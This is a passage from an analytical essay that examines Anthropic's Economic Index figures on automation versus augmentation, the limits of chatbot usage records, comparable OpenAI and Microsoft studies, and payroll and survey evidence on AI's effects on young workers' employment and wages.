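Bottlenecks alone cut the estimate by half or more, a larger reduction than the discount for failures. Anthropic didn't measure the elasticity of substitution for any occupation, so the table gives results for different assumed values without showing which is right. Outside research also suggests that bottlenecks can be severe. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk on work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP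 by only about 2%.

The estimates depend even more on a less visible choice, which was to count only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in Anthropic's sample of a million. Including every task with at least 15 appearances would have raised the estimate to about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic chose the threshold of 200 because it reproduced the 1.8 points from its earlier study, so the agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation.

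Lower productivity estimates can also be good news for some workers. If tasks that only people can do limit output, the people who do them are scarce and may be paid more. Anthropic cites Gans and Goldfarb on this point and adds that labour income may rise only until a job is entirely automated. The halved productivity forecast in The Decoder's headline therefore doesn't mean that the risk to jobs has halved.

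Productivity growth doesn't determine employment. An extra percentage point a year for ten years raises output per hour by about 10.5%. Employers would then need 9.5% fewer hours of work if people bought no more than they otherwise would have, but the same number of hours if people bought 10.5% more. Anthropic points out that with one extra point, US productivity would again grow about as fast as it did around the turn of the century. American employers added millions of jobs in the late 1990s and cut jobs from 2001 to 2003, although productivity grew quickly in both periods.

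## What Claude's usage records leave out

Economists can't tell how a rise in productivity affected jobs without knowing how employers used the time they saved. Anthropic's records contain the user's requests and Claude's answers. They include nothing about the user's employer, any colleague who used to do the task, any job the employer decided not to advertise, or anything else that happened after the conversation.

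### Beyond the end of the conversation

The biggest gap in the usage records is that they don't show what would have happened without Claude. Suppose a shop owner wants to let the flat upstairs and works through a draft lease with Claude. Without Claude, she might have paid a solicitor, copied an old lease or let the flat on a verbal agreement. A solicitor loses a fee only in the first case, but the transcript could be the same in all three.

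One of the January measures comes close to this question. Anthropic had Claude judge whether users could have completed each task alone, and Claude judged that they could for 96% of requests about managing everyday life. But this doesn't show whether they would have done so, and hardly anyone pays a person to plan their week. The survey that Anthropic published in June 2026 addresses the question more directly. In it, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Some paid work is evidently going to Claude, though the survey doesn't show how much.

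The records also leave out the user's job. The Index infers an occupation from the task, and the June survey shows how much the two can differ. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic thinks managers mostly use Claude for something other than managing. If a marketing director uses Claude to write copy that a junior copywriter used to write, the Index counts the conversation under writers. If she reworks the draft a few times, it counts as augmentation, even though the copywriter may have lost the work.

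Anthropic presumably knows which organisations pay for its API, but it says that Clio, the tool behind the Index, analyses only broad patterns and never a particular customer's behaviour. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means the Index cannot show whether a single firm's automated traffic grew over a year while its staff shrank.

Usage records don't show when someone loses a job, and they can mislead, because a laid-off worker who polishes job applications with Claude probably adds to the augmented share. A firm's decision not to replace someone who leaves is even harder to detect. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies for *Working with AI* (2026) and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring, which usage records miss.

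Displacement can also affect people who have never used Claude, such as a translator whose clients start translating their own documents. Appel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that 40% of US employees reported using AI at work. The other 60% were therefore missing from every chatbot's work data, including Anthropic's.

The 52% is also a worldwide figure, although the press mostly discussed it alongside US jobs. In the November data, users in countries with more Claude use per person, which tend to be richer, automated less. The augmented share in the United States could therefore have been somewhat above 52%, which would make the reassuring reading stronger than it looked.

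### Why 52% says so little about work

Only 46% of the November conversations on Claude.ai were for work. Let w be the augmented share of those conversations and n the augmented share of all the others. Then

0.46 × w + 0.54 × n = 0.52

One equation can't settle two unknowns, and in this case it doesn't even narrow the range for w.

| If this share of work conversations was augmented | then this share of the others must have been |
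|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 100% | 11% |

Every row fits the published totals. The totals would show that some work was augmented only if the overall augmented share exceeded 54%, because conversations outside work, which were 54% of the total, could otherwise account for all of it. They would show that some work wasn't augmented only if the overall augmented share fell below 46%. The November figure is between those limits, as is the 53% for February 2026, when work again made up 46% of conversations.

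The same arithmetic gives a much firmer answer for the API, where 74% of records were for work and about 75% were automated. Even if every record outside work was automated, those records would supply only 26 of the 75 percentage points. At least 49 points must therefore come from work, which means that at least 66% of work records (49 of 74) were automated. A journalist who wanted a defensible number about work could have used this one, though it measures automation rather than augmentation.

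The dataset released with the January report narrows the range for Claude.ai, though not all the way, because Anthropic gives both purpose and interaction type for each task but doesn't cross them. If a share u of a task's conversations are for work and a share a are augmented, then the share that are both must lie

between max(0, u + a − 1) and min(u, a)

If 90% of a task's conversations are for work and 60% are augmented, then between 50% and 60% are both, so between 56% and 67% of the work conversations are augmented. That range is useful, but for a task split evenly on both counts, the range is still 0 to 100%.

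How much this helps overall depends on how unevenly tasks split between work and personal use. Anthropic's June report gives some idea, although it sorts conversations by what Claude produced, not by O*NET task. Conversations that produced database queries were 82% work, and those that produced recipes were more than 80% personal. Translation was 42% work and 44% personal, so knowing that a conversation involved translation is almost no help in telling which it was.

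A researcher could narrow the range to a single estimate by assuming that, within each task, people collaborate with Claude as often at work as they do elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful, since someone translating a supplier's contract may well check the wording more carefully than someone translating a menu. Claude labelled every conversation for both purpose and interaction type, so Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing a table that cross-tabulates the two.

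There are conflicting hints about the true figure. Students probably ask for many explanations, which count as augmentation. That would raise the augmented share outside work and imply a figure below 52% for work itself. But Anthropic found in February 2026 that long-standing users were both more likely to use Claude for work and less likely to hand over whole tasks.

### Combining Claude.ai and the API

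Anthropic's data don't show what share of all Claude use was automated, because Anthropic draws equal-sized samples from the two products regardless of their traffic. The automated share was 45% for conversations and 75% for API records, but the average of 60% would be right only if both channels carried equal traffic. The combined figure would be 72% if API records outnumbered conversations nine to one, and 48% if the proportions were reversed.

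Traffic totals wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone would still have to choose whether to count records or hours of work. Weighting the two equal samples by Claude's estimates of how long the average task would take a person (3.1 hours on Claude.ai, 1.7 on the API) lowers the average from 60% to about 56%, even though the usage is the same.

Both samples leave out some business use. Anthropic counts only API traffic that developers send to it directly, which excludes companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex, the cloud services where many large firms already buy their computing. Those companies may automate more or less than Anthropic's direct customers.

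### How stable the figure is

In a sample of a million conversations, random error is about a tenth of a percentage point either way. The other errors matter more, and they would remain even if Anthropic sampled ten million.

Each sample up to February 2026 covered about a week, so it couldn't show how use changes with the seasons. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Use also varies within the week. When Anthropic began sampling continuously, it found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork (its agent for office work) on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That difference mostly evens out in a sample that covers a full week.

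School holidays also affect usage. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework's share of usage fell by five percentage points in countries where schools were in session and by 12 points where most students were on a break. The August 2025 sample, in which automation led, was taken during the northern summer holidays, when students were presumably asking for fewer explanations. But holidays can't be the main reason for the August result, because November's rebound in augmentation came mostly from people reworking drafts, not learning.

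The split between augmentation and automation also depends on the model that classifies the conversations. Anthropic changed that model between August and November, and an earlier change had moved the automated share by four points on identical data. Human checks don't rule out an error of that size, since raters in the first Index paper disagreed with Claude's choice of interaction type for 14 of 150 conversations. Some of those disagreements may have been between two kinds of augmentation, which wouldn't affect the split, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. But augmentation led automation by only seven points in November, so a net error of 3.5 conversations in every hundred would erase the lead.

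The boundary between automation and augmentation isn't very firm. In the first Index paper, a feedback loop, which counts as automation, meant mainly that the user reported errors back to Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic illustrated the same category with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. By the original definitions, that looks like task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The example may just be careless. But if Claude classifies conversations as loosely, a good deal of ordinary redrafting could be counted as either.

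Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups run their own questions through its analysis tool, and reported in August that the answers depend on how a researcher words the question. Poor wording can sort conversations into misleading categories, and such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

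One of the groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, also asked who directs the work. It found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, with Claude assisting, and that they usually adapted what Claude gave them. This makes Claude's use look far more collaborative than the 52% or 53% figures do, most likely because the lab asked a different question. A user who gives precise instructions and takes the first answer is directing the work by Stanford's standard but automating it by the Index's. The lab also found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations, so it is fair to say from the same data that people are in charge and that they delegate important work.

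The figure also changes when Anthropic alters its product or when the mix of users shifts. PPC Land's account of the February data reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely to use it directively. If an advertising campaign raised newcomers' share of conversations by ten percentage points, directive use would therefore rise by almost one point, even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements around the time of the February sample, which brought in many first-time users.

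Finally, users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Someone who has found that Claude can't handle a task in one go may work through it with Claude step by step, do it without Claude, or give up. Only the first choice adds to the augmented share. The 52% therefore describes how people handled the work they thought worth trying with Claude, at a time when models were improving every few months.

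The 52% figure still has some use despite these problems. The interaction types probably capture a real difference between asking for a finished translation and arguing over a draft. Directive use rose 12 points during the first eight months of 2025, which is too large a change for these problems to explain, but they might explain changes of three or four points.

### The March 2026 report

In February 2026, the augmented share on Claude.ai rose by about one percentage point, with small increases in learning and validation. Anthropic wrote in its summary that augmentation had also increased slightly in API traffic, but later wrote that automation there had decreased sharply. The augmented, automated and unmatched shares add up to 100%, so if both statements are right, a rise in records that fit none of the five interaction types must have offset much of the drop in automation.

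This would make sense if the programming tool Claude Code was behind the change, since each of its many small calls becomes a separate record. A call that reads a file or corrects a line may not look like delegation on its own, even if the developer delegated the whole job. PPC Land states that the drop reflects how workflows are classified. Anthropic uses this splitting of work into separate records to explain how tasks are distributed, but doesn't apply it to automation. The explanation is likely but unproven.

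Meanwhile, coding was moving from Claude.ai, the chat product, to the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Such a move can reduce the automated share in both channels while automation grows overall. Suppose, for example, that each channel handles 100 jobs, and 20 coding jobs then move from chat to the API. Of those 20 jobs, 12 were automated in chat and 15 are automated in the API.

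| Automated jobs | Chat | API | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| After the move | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 95 of 120 (79%) | 133 of 200 (66.5%) |

The automation rate falls in chat because the jobs that moved to the API were more automated than the average chat job, and it falls in the API because they are less automated than the average job there. Yet people have handed over three more jobs than before. Anthropic hasn't published the traffic totals needed to tell whether this happened on its products, but a small rise in augmentation on each one isn't evidence against it. Anthropic treated the migration as a warning, writing that it "may signal more imminent transformation of work" in the affected jobs.

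Two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share of API traffic since November. One was sales outreach, including finding likely customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. Growth in a particular line of work is probably a better early sign of displacement than the overall split between automation and augmentation, because it shows researchers which employers to ask about hiring.

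The March report mainly compared long-standing users with newer ones. Long-standing users' conversations were successful more often, by about five percentage points. The gap was three to four points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks and adjusted for factors such as country and choice of model. Long-standing users also iterated more. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users would automate more, but it now said the data suggested the opposite.

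This is decent evidence for the optimistic reading, since it suggests that people don't drift towards handing everything over as they get used to Claude. But users who found Claude disappointing and left no longer appear in the data, and the early adopters who stayed may always have worked this way. An experienced programmer who does move to full delegation will probably do it in Claude Code, which the Claude.ai figures don't cover.

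### The June 2026 report and the move to agents

By June, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". Most use had been conversation a year earlier, but more and more sessions were now long tasks that Claude Code or Cowork carried out with little supervision. Anthropic therefore began reporting chat and Cowork together and classifying what each session produced. The augmented share, which had made headlines in January, wasn't among the main findings of its June report.

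According to the report, people ask for much the same blog posts and articles in chat and in Claude Code. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces an article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

Anthropic found that Claude's autonomy ratings, on the January report's scale from 1 to 5, were higher in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 types of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two thirds of it arose because people delegated more when producing the same things, and the rest because they produced different things. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, far more often than chat did, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Among sessions using the mid-range Sonnet models, the autonomy rating was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code.

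The design of a product affects how much people delegate, perhaps more than the choice of model does. This complicates reading the January figure as a fact about how workers prefer to use AI. If a writer moves from a chat window, which encourages back-and-forth, to a tool that takes one instruction and returns a finished article, her work changes from augmentation to automation even though the task and her attitude to it stay the same.

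Some of the data also supported the augmentation reading. In work conversations linked to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns as in those linked to the worst-paid third, so more effort from Claude went with more effort from the user. Anthropic suggested that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmentation than displacement. That is a fair reading of what happens during a session, but the records leave out any junior colleague who might once have done the work.

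Anthropic also acknowledged the limits of its method, writing that "usage data only carries so much information" and that Claude's effects would show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in its logs. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's web page for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update, so the June edition appears to be the latest.

Anthropic still uses the distinction between automation and augmentation in observed exposure, its measure of how much AI is already doing in each occupation. The measure includes two things that the 52% leaves out. Anthropic rates a job as more exposed if people use Claude for its tasks at work, and if that use is relatively automated or runs through the API.

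### Usage studies from OpenAI and Microsoft

Claude is one product, with unusually many programmers among its users. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff, the Harvard economist David Deming and others, found that computer programming accounted for about 4% of messages. The categories don't match exactly, but that mismatch is far too small to explain the difference.

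The OpenAI study covers ChatGPT's consumer plans up to the middle of 2025, so it is older than Anthropic's January data. It sorts messages by what the user wants and doesn't use the terms augmentation and automation. It classed 49% of messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% as "doing" (requesting a finished output such as an email or code), and 11% as "expressing" (wanting neither).

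These shares measure something different from Anthropic's split, though they look a bit like it. OpenAI classified single messages, so it couldn't classify a long exchange as a collaboration. It counted a request for a draft as "doing" whether the user accepted the draft unchanged or spent an hour reworking it with ChatGPT. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, and many of those requests might count as augmentation in Anthropic's scheme.

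OpenAI published a separate breakdown for messages about work, which Anthropic's January release lacks. "Doing" was the second-largest category across all ChatGPT messages, but its share rose to 56% among messages about work, making it the largest. A newspaper that applied ChatGPT's overall figures to the workplace would have got the order wrong. The users and definitions differ, so this doesn't prove that work on Claude.ai was more automated than the 52% suggests.

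Microsoft's researchers took a different approach in a 2025 paper, also called *Working with AI*. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues studied 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, and labelled each one with both what the user was trying to do and what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is training the user. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

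Anthropic assigns each conversation to a single task, so it can't separate the task a user needs help with from the task AI performs. The distinction matters for jobs because the two tasks may belong to different occupations. When AI helps an office worker with printing, it can augment the office worker's job while automating a technician's task, so any work lost would be the technician's.

Some findings hold for more than one company. Personal use has been growing on both Claude and ChatGPT. On ChatGPT, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Anthropic found that coursework was more common in poorer countries and personal use in richer ones, and noted that Microsoft had found the same pattern. The balance between helping and replacing doesn't generalize from one company to another, because each defined it differently and measured it on different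 users.

None of the three companies' conversation records show what happened to employment. Tomlinson and colleagues warned against inferring job or wage losses from the overlap between an occupation's work and what AI does, because their data don't include how businesses responded.

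## What employment and wage data show

Economists have joined usage records like Anthropic's to payrolls and official labour statistics to find out whether people are losing work or pay because of AI. They usually score each occupation for its exposure to AI, then compare how the more and less exposed occupations have fared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even with more data, anything else that hurt office work after 2022 can look like an effect of AI, because the most exposed occupations are mostly office jobs and the least exposed are jobs like cook and mechanic.

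### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a payroll company whose US clients together employ more than 26 million people. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, mainly by ratings of how much a language model could speed up each O*NET task.

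The data show no mass displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

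The 19% isn't directly comparable with the figures in earlier versions. In the November 2025 version, which was current when Anthropic published its January report, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated a relative decline of 16%, using a regression that removes changes affecting a firm's whole workforce. By the simpler measure they now use, the gap was 15% in July 2025. They prefer this measure because it requires no modelling choices, and they acknowledge in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data processing. The 19% is easier to understand than the earlier 16%, but it does less to rule out other causes.

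The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people for exposed work, which is the form Amodei expected the first losses to take. Since 2022, young workers have been leaving or losing their jobs less often, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Layoffs caused by AI should have made the drop smaller in highly exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and complements knowledge that comes from practice. Occupations that rely more on written knowledge had slower growth among young workers, but that relationship is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for how many graduates work in each occupation.

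### Occupations where Claude use is automated

The same study tests the distinction behind the January headlines. For each occupation, the economists used the Economic Index to measure how much of the related Claude use was automation and how much was augmentation. They then tested whether either was associated with a change in employment, controlling for how much people used Claude for that occupation's tasks.

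The table shows their results from three pooled releases of the Index, including the January 2026 release. Each figure is the difference in employment growth associated with one standard deviation more automation or augmentation, roughly the gap between an average occupation and a fairly high-scoring one. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Age of workers | More automated use | More augmented use |
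|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −8.4%* | −1.0% |
| 26–30 | −4.1%* | −0.2% |
| 31–34 | −1.8% | −0.1% |
| 35–40 | −1.8%* | −1.2% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4%* |
| 50 and over | −0.4% | +1.4%* |

In occupations where people delegate more of the tasks to Claude, employment of the youngest workers has grown more slowly or fallen. The association is weaker among older workers. The March 2025 release gives a similar figure for the youngest group, −9.8%.

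This comparison is more informative about jobs than the overall 52%, most obviously because it includes employment. It also tests whether the automation label is related to demand for workers. If the two were unrelated, the first column should have been close to zero.

Comparing occupations is also less sensitive to classification errors than using the overall split. If a new version of Claude moved four percentage points of every occupation's conversations from augmentation to automation, the overall split would change from 52% augmentation and 45% automation to 48% and 49%, and newspapers could report that automation now exceeded augmentation. But the order of the occupations would not change, and neither would the results in the table.

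The economists summarise the second column by saying that employment is "flat or rising" where AI complements workers. This is a fair summary for workers over 40, but among the youngest workers, augmented use has no detectable association with employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results monthly, also reports no clear pattern for augmentation. The data therefore give some reason to worry about automated use, but little reason to think that augmented use protects new graduates.

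The results also don't show that automation caused the decline. They rely on Claude use in 2025 as a proxy for the use of all AI products since 2022. Work that people can hand to Claude in a single request may also be the work that employers find easiest to cut or send abroad when money is short.

### Rival explanations

Several other changes affected young office workers at about the same time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main ones as possible explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms the researchers could follow from January 2018.

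| Differences between occupations taken into account | Employment gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and might have made firms hire less. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI, so accounting for rates barely changes the results. This is good but incomplete evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected the production of goods. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

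A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic doesn't explain the gap either, since the results are much the same without computer occupations or technology firms.

Remote work is a more contested explanation. If juniors who work from home learn less from colleagues, firms may prefer experienced staff. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work substantially weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found the link in payroll records. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

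Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and the remaining −9.1 points are significant only at the 10% level. With all three factors included, the gap is eight points and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Something that hurt young graduates in general, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could therefore account for much of the result.

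The economists reply that AI may be harming graduates' job prospects in particular, because language models are best at the knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range. They also found a divergence in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a problem limited to graduates wouldn't explain.

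Another objection is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already falling, relative to other occupations, before ChatGPT. It had risen by about 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, and that this reversal was complete by November 2022. They argue that a return to normal would not explain the other 17 points, which came afterwards in a decline that continued for more than three years.

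The payroll sample may also be unrepresentative, because it contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero. In the ADP records, it was 13.2 points over the same period. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations doing much better than unexposed ones. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains part of the difference. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole US economy, though it may be about right for parts of office work.

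None of the rival explanations readily predicts that losses would be largest among the young and in occupations where Claude use is automated. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations also fell most sharply in the states that use Claude most. These results make it likely that AI has affected entry-level hiring, but they don't establish by how much. The economists call their findings descriptive, not causal.

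### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published on 5 March, two of the January report's lead authors used Anthropic's usage data to look for job losses themselves. They began by scoring each occupation's observed exposure. A task counts towards it only if a language model could in theory make the task at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software, and if Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. The score is then

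observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)

Anthropic's measure of displacement risk weights a task at 1 if its recorded use is fully automated, 0.5 if its use is augmented, and 0 if the task doesn't count. A clerk who spends half the week on invoices, and whose other tasks don't count, has an exposure of 50% if people hand invoices over to Claude and 25% if they work through them with Claude. The measure therefore treats augmented work as half as risky as automated work.

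The choice of one half is a judgement. Massenkoff and McCrory report that other reasonable choices hardly change the ranking of occupations. It is therefore fairly safe to say which jobs are more exposed than others, but the percentages themselves are not exact.

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Claude covers 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory speed up 94%.

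Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to check whether exposed workers were losing their jobs. They compared unemployment rates for the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure. The gap between the two rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

The test would have clearly detected a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, an increase about as severe as the 2007–2009 recession caused for the whole workforce. But it can detect only differences of at least about one percentage point, so it could have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5%. The exposed workers also differ greatly from the comparison group. Before ChatGPT, they earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, and the pandemic had shown that a shock can affect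 the two groups very differently.

Young workers' unemployment in exposed occupations was flat as well. Massenkoff and McCrory then measured hiring as the share of all people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job in each kind of occupation each month. Starts in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. Starts in the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and averaged 14% less than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. The result was barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop for workers over 25.

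The result supports the payroll study because it comes from a different source and also points to hiring in the same age group. But the support is weak, because people sometimes misreport job changes in surveys, and those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or returned to education.

Anthropic first published the chart of these job starts with its two labels swapped, and corrected it on 8 March, according to TechInformed. For three days, the chart appeared to show hiring slowing in the occupations that AI doesn't affect, though the error didn't affect the estimate.

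### McCrory's July essay

McCrory posted his essay on the social network X in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg's article on the essay, he had repeated the March comparison with newer government data and again found that unemployment hadn't worsened for exposed workers relative to others. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades.

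Peregian Digital Hub's summary of the essay, *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), includes two more of his observations. Workers weren't changing occupations faster than before, and output per hour had grown by 2.0% a year since early 2022, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic. He acknowledged that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had weakened, but said AI's effect was hard to separate from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter money and remote work.

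Most of this evidence covers the whole economy, so an effect limited to young office workers would barely show up in it. It is good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, though few researchers claim it has, and it is much weaker evidence about entry-level hiring.

"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote, at least not because of AI. By July 2027 it should be clear whether unemployment has risen, though people may still argue about the cause.

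### Pay in exposed occupations

AI could also hurt workers by slowing wage growth. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, combined Anthropic's exposure scores with government pay and employment data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5, and compared those occupations with all the others before and after the start of 2023. Real wage growth in the exposed occupations was 6.7 percentage points lower, but they found no significant effect on employment. They estimated that the slower wage growth cost 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

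Edlich and Slok work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, and investors may like to hear that companies are keeping the gains from AI. The paper's employment finding also agrees with what Slok, Apollo's chief economist, had already said publicly. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June that he saw AI creating jobs. None of this makes the paper wrong, but its design has several problems.

The highly exposed group contains only 11 occupations, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). In a group this small, one or two occupations whose pay fell for unrelated reasons can shift the result, and the usual significance tests tend to overstate its certainty. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 24.3% drop for service workers, may be based on only one or two exposed occupations, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it.

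A different measure of exposure might have put different occupations in the exposed group. In the same month, Slok (2026) wrote in *AI Exposure* that there was no consensus about what exposure means. The paper compares five measures and finds that they disagree more about highly exposed occupations than about others.

The finding of "no detectable employment effect" does not rule out job losses. The paper's central estimate is that employment in exposed occupations fell by about 6%, almost the same as the estimate for wages, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The wage result is statistically significant only because wages vary less. The paper also finds very large, statistically significant falls in employment in two subgroups, service workers and the second-lowest quarter of occupations by pay. Edlich and Slok nevertheless conclude that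 the first effect of AI has been on wages rather than employment.

The timing is another difficulty, as they partly concede. If employers raised pay quickly after the pandemic to fill in-person jobs, office workers' pay would have fallen behind even without AI. The claim that firms are capturing the gains is also an inference, because the paper has no data on profits.

Other research on pay is mixed. Azar and colleagues found a wage decline in highly exposed occupations, which gives the Apollo result some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young workers' employment. The study's records leave out bonuses, overtime and share awards, which make up a large part of pay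 in many exposed occupations, so it would have missed any cuts to them.

### Studies that don't rely on Claude's records

In its main test, which did not use exposure scores, Yale's Budget Lab examined whether the mix of occupations in the United States was changing unusually fast, as it should if AI were moving large numbers of people out of some kinds of work. Anthropic's March paper notes that the changes had been unremarkable as of October 2025. The test is robust but coarse, because a drop in hiring among one age group would barely alter the mix.

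Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' own accounts of their chatbot use to national employment registers. In a 2025 paper, they found only small effects on the labour market. Their design has the strength of identifying people who use AI instead of inferring use from job titles. But comparing users with non-users is difficult, because firms that adopt AI may differ from others to begin with, and a graduate whom nobody hired has no workplace in which to use it. Denmark's labour market also differs from that of the United States, and the models of 2026 can do far more than those the study covered.

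Two sets of US government records provide some contrary evidence. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker found similar patterns by age and industry in administrative data, which cover far more employers than ADP does. They also cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. If that finding holds up, the job losses come from layoffs as well as reduced hiring.

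Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured exposure to AI task by task from 2010 to 2023, a period mostly before chatbots. Demand for labour fell in tasks that AI could do. But when the exposure was concentrated in a few of an occupation's tasks, workers shifted their effort to the rest, which offset some of the loss. Gans and Goldfarb describe this mechanism in theory, and it may help explain why employment of experienced workers has held up.

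All the studies based on occupations could miss a real effect. A US survey cited by Edlich and Slok found that exposure measures explain only about half of the variation in AI adoption between workers. When researchers place many heavy users in the "unexposed" group and many non-users in the "exposed" group, the two groups look more alike than they should. A finding of no effect on unemployment is therefore slightly weaker evidence that AI has not affected it.

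### How unemployment can stay low while hiring falls

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). In November, 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate still fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people.

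The unemployment rate is a poor guide to hiring, as the November figures show. It counts only people who have no job and are actively looking for one. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and goes back to college isn't counted as unemployed, and neither is one who takes a job in a café. Someone who has never worked and is looking for a job raises the national rate, but has no previous occupation to report. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that such people are missing from their comparison of exposed and unexposed workers.

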